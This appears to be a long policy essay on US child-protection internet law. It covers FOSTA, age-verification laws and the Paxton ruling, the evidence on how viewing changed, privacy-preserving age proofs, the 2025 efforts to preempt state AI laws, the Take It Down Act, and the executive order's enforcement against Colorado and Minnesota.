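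The new crime is to own, manage or operate an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person. The maximum sentence is ten years, rising to 25 if the defendant promoted the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregarded that the conduct contributed to sex trafficking. People injured by these aggravated offences may sue for damages, and a court must order restitution where the offence contributed to trafficking.

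FOSTA's new crime, in its basic form, requires neither a child nor coercion. Federal law defines sex trafficking as commercial sex that involves force, fraud or coercion, or anyone under 18. Prostitution between consenting adults is illegal in 49 states but is not in itself a federal crime. FOSTA's official title refers only to the "sexual exploitation of children or sex trafficking", but Congress also declared that Section 230 was never meant to protect websites that unlawfully promote prostitution, according to the summary in LegiScan's *US HB1865*. The debate focused on young people. The Congressional Record's *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act* lists articles that members entered, including one with a headline in which police said that recruiters had targeted every 16-year-old girl in Fresno.

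Supporters wanted the new crime to be broad because advertisements rarely, if ever, reveal that the person on offer is a child or acting under duress, so a prosecutor who has to prove that a website knew will usually fail. Proving that the operator meant to promote prostitution is much easier. The Justice Department nevertheless told the House in February 2018 that the crime was broader than necessary, because it would reach local arrangements between consenting adults. In Schneider and Ingram's terms, Congress argued for the law on behalf of "dependents" and placed part of the burden on "deviants", who had few defenders in either chamber.

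### Prosecutions, damages and sex workers

FOSTA required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report on the restitution and damages that victims obtained under the new crime. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found none. Between 2014 and 2020 the Justice Department brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who controlled platforms in the online sex market. Only one, in June 2020, charged the new crime, and prosecutors had not sought restitution in it. One person had sued for damages under the provision, in November 2020, and a court dismissed the suit in March 2021. Officials explained that the law was still new and prosecutors were succeeding with older statutes.

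GAO's figures include claims under the new crime but not suits in which victims relied on the trafficking statute and FOSTA's new exception to Section 230. Gretta Goodwin, the GAO official responsible for the report, told the magazine Filter that it might be premature to call a three-year-old law useless, although she agreed that it had not produced a wave of prosecutions.

Both sides of the debate over FOSTA cite Backpage. Federal authorities seized the site on 6 April 2018, five days before Trump signed FOSTA, and charged its operators under existing laws. Critics conclude that FOSTA was unnecessary. Its supporters had a different complaint. The New Republic quotes Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, telling reporters that year that his office convicted traffickers "in case after case" but could not pursue the websites that had profited from their advertisements. State prosecutors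 and victims could not pursue such websites, and the federal seizure of one site did not change that.

Supporters can also reply that prosecution counts miss websites that closed out of fear of the law. Within days of the Senate vote, Craigslist shut its personal advertisements and Reddit closed several forums. GAO reported that many people who ran sex-market platforms moved them abroad after April 2018 and that buyers and sellers scattered across other sites. But it also found that the move abroad, complicated payment systems and wider use of social media made evidence harder to gather. The seizure and the signing were five days apart, so nobody can say how much of this FOSTA caused.

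Sex workers' accounts mostly describe harm. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, in *Erased* (2020), surveyed 98 of them online. About 72 per cent said their finances had become less stable since the law, and around a third reported more violence from clients. Blunt and Wolf recruited through activist networks, so the sample probably leans towards opponents of FOSTA, and respondents could not separate the law's effect from the loss of Backpage. Even so, the law plausibly caused harm, because advertising online let sex workers screen clients before meeting them, and those who lost it sometimes went back to the street. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* reports that the GAO report drew little interest in Congress, which has not reviewed the law. Opponents of the Kids Online Safety Act, a later federal bill that would give platforms a duty of care, often point to FOSTA as a warning.

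The courts then narrowed the exception for civil claims. In *Does v. Reddit* (2022), victims of CSAM and their parents sued Reddit, where users had posted the images. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the exception applies only if the website's own conduct violates the criminal trafficking ban. Earning advertising money from pages where users commit crimes is not enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, which left the exception of little use to parents of abused children, though Congress had passed it for people like them.

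In July 2023 an appeals court in Washington also narrowed the new crime in FOSTA, which made the law easier to defend. The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, a sexual freedom group, and others had challenged the law as a threat to speech about sex work. The court upheld it but read "promote or facilitate" to mean aiding and abetting prostitution. Under that reading, it is not a crime to advocate legalising prostitution or to publish safety advice.

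### From Louisiana to the Supreme Court

Louisiana's Republican-controlled legislature passed its age verification law in June 2022, and a Democratic governor signed it. From 1 January 2023, any commercial website with more than a third of its content "harmful to minors" had to verify that visitors were adults, using a digital identity card, a government document or a commercial method based on records such as a mortgage. No official enforced the first version, but sites that failed to check ages could face private lawsuits. This made such laws hard to challenge in advance. In August 2023 a federal judge dismissed an industry suit against Utah's similar law because the officials being sued did not enforce it. Louisiana soon allowed its attorney general to seek fines of $5,000 a day.

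Other states copied the text closely. *Pornography Age Verification Laws* (2026), from Daily Citizen, the news site of the Christian group Focus on the Family, describes the laws as helping parents and quotes Politico's phrase "perhaps the most bipartisan laws in the country". By autumn 2023, Texas could fine a website up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more if a minor gained access.

A pornography trade association, the Free Speech Coalition, sued Texas over its age-verification law. Judge David Ezra blocked the law the day before it was due to take effect. Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech* reports that he did so partly because he thought there were less restrictive ways to protect children. The appeals court reversed him on age checks and struck down only a requirement to display health warnings. The Supreme Court upheld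 the law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* on 27 June 2025.

The outcome depended on how closely judges must examine such a law. American courts use three levels of review for restrictions on speech of this kind:

- **Strict scrutiny** requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.
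- **Rational basis** requires only that the legislature could reasonably have believed the law would help. The Court used it in *Ginsberg*, the 1968 magazine case.

The Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to COPA in 2004. In *Paxton*, the appeals court applied rational basis, the most lenient test, but the Supreme Court chose intermediate scrutiny. That test did not require Texas to show that age checks were the least restrictive option, so the argument about filters that had defeated COPA no longer mattered.

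Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that a state may keep minors from material that is obscene for them, and that requiring proof of age is the ordinary way to do so, as with sales of alcohol and tobacco. In his view, adults have a right to see the material but no right to avoid proving their age, so the law "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults". He also rejected rational-basis review, because the law does place some burden on adults.

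He also distinguished the earlier rulings, arguing that the 1996 and 1998 federal laws had in effect banned speech that adults may see, with an age check only as a defence at trial, whereas Texas required the check itself. He added that in 2004 the Court had decided only whether to keep COPA on hold, when few people could have foreseen children carrying smartphones that stream video. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) treats the lower standard as a possible shift in the Court's approach.

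Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the Court's precedents already required strict scrutiny. The Texas law applies to speech because of its content and burdens adults who want to read it, and, according to the Federalist Society's summary of her argument, the Court had applied strict scrutiny to similar laws in four earlier cases. She said the law might pass that test, but she wanted the state to show that it could not protect children equally well while burdening adults less. The disagreement therefore concerns who bears the risk if the legislature is wrong about a law's usefulness, and the majority left most of that risk with adult readers.

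### Laws that cover more than pornography

States have had much less success extending age checks to lawful speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that minors have speech rights of their own and that states cannot create new categories of speech to restrict for them. Most social media posts are lawful for a fifteen-year-old to read, so *Paxton* does not obviously apply to them. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, has used this argument in many states. In March 2025 a federal judge struck down an Arkansas law that required social media companies to verify ages and obtain parents' consent. In December 2025 another judge blocked a Texas law that would have made app stores do the same before a minor could download almost anything, comparing it to making bookshops check every customer's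 age at the door.

Two state laws covered both pornography and other online services, which allows an unusually direct comparison. Florida's 2024 law restricted social media accounts for younger teenagers and required age checks on pornography sites. A judge blocked the social media restrictions in June 2025, and the plaintiffs dropped their challenge to the age checks a month later, after *Paxton*. Much of a 2023 Texas law on digital services also failed in court, while its pornography provisions stayed in force, according to AVPA's *State laws for adult content*. Both parts of each law were meant to protect the same children, but only the pornography provisions covered speech that was already unlawful to give to minors. The legal explanation for the survival of child protection would predict these outcomes.

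The line is not yet settled, however. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a social media law while litigation continued, even though Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional. That November an appeals court also let Florida enforce its restrictions during litigation. A law can operate for months or years before a final ruling.

The pornography laws face no such doubt. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counted 25 states with active laws in January 2026 and concluded that mandatory checks are now a lasting feature of American internet law. AVPA, the trade association of age-check vendors, counted at least 27 by September, after West Virginia and Iowa joined. Kansas applies its rule when a quarter of a site's pages are pornographic, instead of a third, and a violation in Tennessee is a felony. Utah has added a two per cent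 excise tax, and its attempt to deal with users who disguise their location is in litigation. North Dakota now also requires device makers, operating systems and app stores to send websites a signal of the user's age. In Minnesota, however, an attempt to bring a bill to the House floor failed on a 67 to 67 tie.

Yandle's theory predicts a commercial beneficiary, and the vendors in AVPA are an obvious candidate. Many of the statutes name commercial age verification as a lawful method, which gives vendors an interest in keeping the laws but does not show that they got them passed. The larger winners may be websites that ignore the law and take customers from those that obey it. These websites, which did not need to lobby, resemble Yandle's bootleggers more closely than the vendors do.

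### What happened to viewing

Pornhub, the largest pornography site, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked all visitors, including adults, in nearly every state that later required checks. XVideos, its main competitor, belongs to a Czech company and kept operating without checks. Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used this difference to study how people reacted. They used Google searches in states without a law to estimate what searches in each state with one would have looked like otherwise. Their method, synthetic control, fits the comparison to each state's search pattern before the law, and the difference afterwards is the estimated effect. They registered their four predictions in advance, then varied their assumptions across 3,200 estimates to see whether the results changed.

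All four predictions held. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51 per cent and searches for XVideos rose by 48.1 per cent. Searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location by routing traffic through a server elsewhere, rose by 23.6 per cent, and searches for "porn" rose by about 4 per cent. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), reports the same main figures and concludes that total consumption probably fell. The percentages cannot be added because each is relative to a different starting level. Search data also cannot distinguish children from adults, and Google assigns VPN users to the wrong state.

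A 2026 study dealt with the last problem by following devices. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used a commercial panel of about 550,000 American internet users whose software recorded the sites they visited, with or without a VPN, between 2022 and 2024. The economists compared how viewing changed in states where Pornhub shut down with states where it had not. Their accounting starts from 100 hours spent on the 25 leading pornography sites before the laws:

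| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Already on sites that never complied, so unaffected | 50 |
| Stayed on complying sites, apparently through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from complying to non-complying sites | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

*Table 2. Response to age verification laws, rounded, from Brown and colleagues.*

Half of all viewing time was on sites that never introduced an age check, which was the largest gap. Blocking every VPN would not have affected that viewing. States have begun to pursue the foreign sites, and Florida has sued XVideos, but those suits came after the period Brown and colleagues studied.

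The study's main limit for child protection is that everyone in the panel was an adult. The data also left out private browsing, where much of this viewing may take place. Brown and colleagues looked for indirect signs of what minors did but called the evidence inconclusive. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, mostly because more of them seem to have used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers would too. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in homes with children than in those without, which suggests the opposite.

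Better evidence about minors comes from Britain, where the law has required strong age checks on all pornography services since July 2025. *Children's Passive Online Measurement* (2026), a study by the regulator Ofcom, tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a four-week period, 8 per cent of the children visited a pornography service, and half of those, 4 per cent of the total, reached at least one without age checks. Nearly two-thirds of visits lasted under ten seconds. Ofcom infers that some children were going from site to site looking for one that would let them in, and describes a 14-year-old boy who tried 21 in an evening and found several that did.

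Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) concluded that age checks help to prevent children from seeing pornography, but warned that sites without them are still too easy to find. The tracking data fit this conclusion but don't prove it, because Ofcom changed its method after an earlier round and made no comparison with the period before the checks. The children also knew that researchers were watching, and none was older than 14. Age checks are hardest to enforce on determined 16-year-olds, a group that neither country has measured well.

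Even a proven drop in viewing would not show that the laws protect minors from harm. Lang and colleagues note that studies of young people and pornography are mostly correlational, since researchers cannot ethically show it to children. Teenagers who watch more of it report lower self-esteem and more depressive symptoms, but troubled teenagers may be more inclined to watch. The Supreme Court did not need to settle this, because intermediate scrutiny leaves such predictions largely to legislatures. That test still requires the laws to be "substantially related" to protecting minors, and the economist George Ford questions whether they pass even that. His *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (2025) uses search data to argue that the laws are easy to avoid and burden adults heavily.

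### The privacy objection and the technical reply

A website that checks a visitor's driving licence might keep a copy, unlike a shop assistant who glances at it, and many people would pay to keep what they view on these sites secret. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor that handled appeals over age. Most of the state laws forbid companies to keep the data, but visitors cannot confirm that a company has complied. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also argues that age checks spread to other products, and cites proposals to require them for skincare products in California.

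Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Online Age Verification Is Not the Same as Flashing Your ID* (2024) argues that these fears deter adults. One subscription site said that fewer than 5 per cent of visitors completed its age check, and in a French experiment only 1.7 per cent went ahead even when offered free content. These figures come from a campaign group, and some of the people who gave up may have been minors, whom the check was meant to stop. But few adults will upload a passport when a site without checks is one click away, so the privacy objection is connected to the finding about non-complying sites.

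The usual reply is that a site needs only to confirm that the visitor is over 18. Louisiana's check came closer to this than any other state's, because the state's digital identity system sent the site little more than confirmation that the visitor was an adult. A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof can go further, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

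1. A trusted body, such as a licensing office, checks a person's documents once and puts a digitally signed credential, including the date of birth, on that person's phone.
2. When a website asks for proof of age, it sends a random number that it has not used before.
3. The phone computes a proof that it holds a genuine credential, that the birth date is at least 18 years ago, and that the proof responds to this particular number.
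4. The website checks the proof against the issuer's public key. It learns neither the name nor the birth date, and the random number stops anyone from reusing an old proof.

The issuer does not need to take part in the last three steps, so it does not learn which sites the person visits. Google published code for such a system in July 2025.

The method has weaknesses that better mathematics cannot fix. It proves that the phone holds an adult's credential, but not who is holding the phone. If proofs cannot be linked, one adult can also pass the check for hundreds of strangers without anyone noticing. Remedies such as limiting the number of proofs or asking for a fingerprint reduce anonymity or convenience. People without a recent phone or official papers need another way to prove their age. Few state laws require the private method where a cheaper one exists, although Florida requires pornography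 sites to offer at least one anonymous option. Age checks could still be far more private than most of those in use, but a visitor may be unable to tell which kind a site is using. The same problem arises when companies check the ages of chatbot users.

### Whether the mention of children moves opinion

Age verification has divided the public less than it has divided lawyers. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of the research, finds that polls often show 70 to 80 per cent support for strict checks on adult sites, and that 71 per cent of American adults favoured age verification for new social media accounts in a 2023 poll. Respondents also worried about privacy and data security. These polls cannot show that concern for children produced the support. Only about a third of Americans regard pornography as morally acceptable, so some supporters of age checks may simply want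 less pornography.

A German survey came closer to separating the motives. In *Attitudes towards Client-Side Scanning for CSAM, Terrorism, Drug Trafficking, Drug Use and Tax Evasion in Germany* (2023), Lisa Geierhaas, Fabian Otto, Maximilian Häring and Matthew Smith asked a representative sample about software that searches the content on a person's own device, where encryption does not protect it. Apple had announced such a system for CSAM in 2021 and withdrawn it after protests, and the European Commission proposed a law in 2022 that could have required something similar. The survey kept the intrusion the same and varied the crime the software was meant to detect.

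Most respondents accepted scanning to fight child abuse and to fight terrorism, but support dropped significantly for lesser crimes. If concern for children had a unique power to make people accept surveillance, support should have been much lower for terrorism too. The result fits better with people weighing how serious the crime is, and child abuse is among the most serious. The survey is only indirect evidence about framing, however, because it compared different crimes rather than presenting the same measure with and without a reference to children. Research on the point is scarce. As late as November 2025, *Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg* (2025), a German legal and technical study of access to encrypted messages, reported no known research on public acceptance of the European proposal itself.

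Even among those who accepted scanning, only 20 per cent said they were not worried about its abuse. Geierhaas and her colleagues warned against treating majority support as unlimited permission.

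## 2025: the attempt to block state AI laws

On 19 May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Three days later the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 for a budget bill that would have stopped the states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, had introduced the Take It Down Act and became the leading advocate in the Senate for blocking state AI laws.

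### The ten-year ban

Republicans moved the budget bill, which Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill", through a procedure called reconciliation. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. All its provisions must affect federal spending or revenue, and the Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises on whether each one does.

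*Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) is a critical history of the ban, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. The House version covered state and local laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI. It exempted laws that "facilitate" AI, as well as criminal laws, but had no exemption for child safety. States could still have prosecuted a man who used AI to make sexual images of a child, but could not have enforced a civil rule requiring a chatbot company to protect its younger users. Alvarez thought the definitions were broad enough to cover almost any computational tool.

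Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia who voted for the bill, said in June that she had not known it contained the ban, that the ban violated states' rights, and that she would have voted no if she had known. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill.

In the Senate, Cruz's first version left out the exemption for criminal laws. Utah had recently extended its definition of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to images made with AI, and Alvarez argues that Cruz's version could have overridden that law. Cruz had just written a federal statute against such images, so he almost certainly did not intend this, but a defendant's lawyer could still have relied on the wording.

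The parliamentarian also had concerns about the ban, and Cruz rewrote it to tie it more closely to broadband money. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) gives states $42.5 billion to extend fast internet connections, and the budget bill added $500 million. Supporters could present the new version as a choice, since a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws only if it wanted a share of the new money. Alvarez and her colleagues thought the text probably put the whole programme at risk. Whether states risked only the new money or all of it mattered legally as well as politically, because the Supreme Court has limited how far Congress can use federal money to steer states.

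### The exemption for child safety

At the end of June Cruz agreed a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee who had spent years promoting the Kids Online Safety Act. It cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on subjects including children's online safety, CSAM, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. These laws were exempt only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

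Nearly every child safety law burdens the companies it covers, so the exemption depended on how courts read "undue" and "disproportionate". If a state required companies to stop their chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors, a company would have to estimate its users' ages, change its filters and keep records. It could call that burden "disproportionate", since a website publishing similar text had no such duty, and "undue", since the burden fell on every user in order to protect a few. The state would then have to defend its law under the federal statute before enforcing it.

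A criminal law against making CSAM would have been much safer, because it punishes the person who makes the image and costs an AI developer almost nothing. The exemption therefore protected laws against offenders firmly and laws against companies only weakly, although its text listed both subjects together.

Delay also favoured the companies. Alvarez points out that private parties could have sued to enforce the ban. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 spent ten years in court without taking effect, and a dispute over whether a chatbot law was exempt could have outlasted a five-year ban. Fairplay's *Statement* (2025) supports this reading. The children's advocacy group said that the attempt to put preemption into a must-pass bill that year would still have overridden state laws on addictive algorithms and children's data, despite the child safety exemption its backers cited.

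The sponsors included the condition because a state could otherwise have escaped the ban by labelling any AI regulation a child safety law. But they could have prevented this more narrowly, for instance by exempting only duties owed to users under 18.

Blackburn abandoned the compromise within about a day. In the statement that Alvarez quotes, she said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law before it blocked state AI laws. In the early hours of 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

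### Who opposed the ban, and why

Cruz most needed Blackburn's support, and children were the first of her three concerns. But child safety does not explain the whole result. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports protests from privacy groups, state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators, who called the ban "reckless". Seventeen Republican governors also wrote to the leaders of Congress to oppose it. Their main objection, the loss of state power, would have applied equally to a ban that exempted every child safety law.

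Blackburn's word "creators" referred mainly to musicians. Copyright is federal law, so the ban did not threaten it directly, but Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to imitate a singer's voice without permission. The music industry is one of the state's largest. This resembles Yandle's alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, though much larger companies were on the other side. Alvarez reports that big technology firms and their trade groups lobbied for the ban.

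Consumer and civil rights groups had broader concerns. States had passed or were considering laws on algorithmic discrimination, prices set by tracking individual customers, police use of face recognition, and election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The compromise exempted laws against deceptive practices but not most of these. If it had passed, workers wrongly rejected by hiring algorithms would probably have lost more legal protection than children whose images were abused.

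The margin of 99 to 1 overstates the opposition. Republicans had 53 senators, so four defections would have defeated the ban if every Democrat opposed it. Once Blackburn changed sides, the ban's supporters had little to gain from a recorded vote for it, because it was going to fail and opponents could portray the vote as one against children. Alvarez, who wanted the ban to fail, concludes that it failed because of its drafting and the budget rules, not because nearly all senators oppose blocking state AI laws. Cruz promised to try again.

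The vote gives some support to the theory that no politician wants to be seen opposing children. But the ban failed even though its text already included an exemption for children. The ban's critics persuaded Blackburn that the exemption was too weak, and other objections to the ban remained.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act had almost no opposition in Congress. The Senate passed it without a recorded vote in February 2025, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2. Melania Trump, the president's wife, campaigned for it. So did Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 when a classmate used an AI app to make fake nude pictures of her. Her family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove them.

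The first part of the act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person. It treats an image altered or generated by AI, which it calls a "digital forgery", much like a real photograph. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the victim did not consent, that the image was not a matter of public concern, and that publication was meant to cause harm or did cause it. If the victim is under 18, consent is irrelevant, but prosecutors must prove an intent to humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

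The second part applies to websites and apps that mainly host what their users post. They must give victims a way to report an image, remove it within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Companies had a year to prepare before these requirements took effect on 19 May 2026. The FTC enforces them and can seek civil penalties, because the act treats a failure to comply as a breach of an FTC rule.

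The short deadline helps victims, since an image can spread through a school in an afternoon. It also gives platforms a strong reason to delete images before checking whether the requests are valid. The EFF and other digital rights groups objected that the act has no penalty for false requests and no way for the person who posted an image to contest its removal. They worried that people would use it to suppress lawful criticism. Trump added to that worry in March 2025 when he told Congress that he planned to use the law himself.

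Even if every platform complies, the act does little to restrict the making of images. Platforms must remove an image only after it has been published and the victim complains, and this duty does not apply to an app that makes a fake nude picture and gives it to the person who asked for it.

Unlike most laws that Congress has passed in the name of children, the Take It Down Act covers victims of every age. This carried little political risk for its sponsors because adults benefit without having to do anything, whereas an age check requires every adult to prove their age.

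### The defence bill and the executive order

The ban's supporters tried again in the autumn. On 17 November 2025 Steve Scalise, the second-ranking Republican in the House, said that his party's leaders were considering adding a ban on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes that act every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump endorsed the idea the next day and asked for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", according to Quinlan. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that the plan had nothing to do with defence. He said its opponents included children's safety groups as well as consumer, civil rights and states' rights organisations. Negotiators released the compromise text of the defence bill in early December without the ban.

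Trump then signed the executive order of 11 December. Section 1 calls for a national framework that would "ensure that children are protected", but that section is a statement of purpose and is not binding. The table below, based on the Federal Register text, sets out the sections that require action. Only one has an exception for child safety.

| Section | Who must act | What the order requires | Exception for child safety |
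|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | None |
| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026 | None |
| 5 | Commerce Department and all agencies | Deny some broadband money to states on the list; consider conditions on other grants | None |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal reporting standard that overrides state ones | None |
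| 7 | Federal Trade Commission | Explain when federal law overrides state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | None |
| 8 | White House advisers | Draft a law for Congress that overrides state AI laws | Yes, in 8(b) |

*Table 3. The executive order of 11 December 2025.*

The exception in section 8(b) is also weaker than it looks, because under section 9(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If the advisers had drafted a law overriding every state rule for children, no state could have gone to court to stop them.

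Section 5 could affect far more money than the broadband programme. Under it, every federal agency must consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while they receive the money. A state with a strict chatbot law might therefore have to choose between enforcing it and keeping an unrelated grant.

Section 4 singles out two kinds of state law for the Commerce Department's list: laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs", and laws that might force companies to disclose or report information in breach of the Constitution. Many child safety laws rely on disclosure. The law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) advised clients that laws protecting children were unlikely targets, but it also named California's companion chatbot law, which imposes special duties towards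 minors, among the disclosure laws likely to attract scrutiny.

### Sacks's assurance and the critics

Before the order appeared, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote online that the administration had heard the concerns about "the 4 C's" (child safety, communities, creators and censorship) and that all four "are protected". On child safety, he said preemption would not apply to "generally applicable" state laws, such as those requiring online platforms to protect children from predators or sexually explicit material. Generally applicable laws are not specific to AI, so a statute written only for chatbots would not qualify. Sacks's assurance was therefore narrower than section 8(b), which refers to child safety protections of any kind.

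Adam Conner examined the assurance for the Center for American Progress in *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*. He argues that the order could easily have exempted child safety laws from lawsuits and funding cuts, and that the omission is telling because section 4 does turn another of the four C's, censorship, into an instruction to list laws that alter "truthful outputs". Fairplay saw "many reasons to be skeptical" and added that laws protecting parents and carers from AI also protect children.

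Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University, went further in the National Education Policy Center's *Tomorrow's Mess*. He concluded from conversations with governors' offices that Sacks had been deliberately misleading Republican governors by presenting the exception in section 8 as if it covered the whole order. He thought Sacks could choose to target New York's law on addictive feeds and Nebraska's children's design code. Mock did not name the governors, so nobody else can check the accusation, but his reading of the order is correct.

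Criticism also came from outside the left. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an anti-pornography group, told its supporters in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* that the story of a carve-out was "not the full truth". It gave them letters to send to the attorney general and the commerce secretary.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, agreed with all of them about the wording but expected a different outcome. In *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, she predicted that officials would treat section 8(b) as a statement of policy and apply it throughout the order. Her first reason was that state laws on AI-made CSAM mostly punish the people who make or share the images, so they do not obstruct AI companies. She also thought it would be foolish for an unpopular administration to sue states over child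 protection while the public was preoccupied with the files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier charged with sex trafficking of minors. Finally, dozens of states had laws on AI-made CSAM, and she expected the government to have too few staff to sue them all, so officials would welcome a list of subjects to ignore.

Pfefferkorn expected the administration to show the same restraint towards laws on chatbots and minors. She gave the example of a law forbidding chatbots to tell minors how to tie a noose. Such a law would make a model withhold true information, which seems contrary to section 7, but she thought no one in the administration would challenge it. She nevertheless called the order "very bad" and considers many children's laws terrible ideas.

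### What the government has done under the order

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape* explains that the task force had not yet sued any state, partly because the order expected the Commerce Department to identify targets first. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the Commerce Department's list of targets was more than a month late, and that the FTC's statement was late too.

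The delay held up other parts of the order, because the broadband penalty applies only to states on the list and the Federal Communications Commission's review of reporting rules begins only after the list appears. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit dated 27 August, credits the order with the task force and a process for identifying state policies, but does not mention a published list. It also describes the national framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026, which would preserve state powers over child protection and became the basis for that year's negotiations over preemption.

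In April, without waiting for the list, the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit against Colorado by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Colorado's law, the only state law named in the order, required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", for example in software that screens job applicants. In its announcement, the department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request to block it. Colorado has since revised the act.

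The FTC also targeted Colorado when it published its overdue statement as a proposal. It argued that federal law overrides a state law that pushes companies to distort their models' output, and took comments until 31 July 2026. The proposal poses little danger to laws on CSAM. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC proposes new policy on AI accuracy*, a company that blocks illegal content raises no issue under it. Pfefferkorn's noose example is harder, because information about knots is legal.

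Until August 2026, the government had chosen a target with no connection to children. That changed with a dispute over Minnesota's law against "nudification", the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a nude one. The law passed the state's House by 132 votes to 1 and its Senate by 65 to 0. It applies to providers of the tool, not users, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. In his office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026), Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison described the law's purpose as protecting all Minnesotans, "most especially our children". xAI, whose chatbot Grok can generate images, sued five days before the law took effect on 1 August.

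On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets it give its opinion without becoming a party. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reports that the department said it shared Minnesota's goal and took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but objected that the law went further than federal statutes, including the Take It Down Act. Federal law requires that a person act knowingly, applies when an adult has not consented, and exempts matters of public concern. Minnesota's law has none of these limits. The department said the law could cover an AI-made picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, because its definition of intimate parts includes the breast and inner thigh. The department also cited the administration's policy of a single national standard.

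These objections are serious, and someone with no interest in helping xAI could have raised them from the *Reno* ruling. A state could meet most of them by adding an exception for consent. Minnesota's lawyers answered that a company's terms of service do not prevent abuse, since xAI was still reporting tens of thousands of users who made such images. Ellison's office had also told the court about a "staggering amount" of CSAM from nudification software.

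The filing partly confirms both sides' predictions. The critics had correctly warned that nothing in section 3 would stop the Justice Department from opposing a law that a state defended as child protection. But Pfefferkorn had based her optimism on laws that punish users, and had noted that states were beginning to target nudification services instead. Minnesota's law targets these services. It also covers adults, and most of the department's examples depend on that. The filing is therefore weak evidence of how the department would treat a law written only for children.

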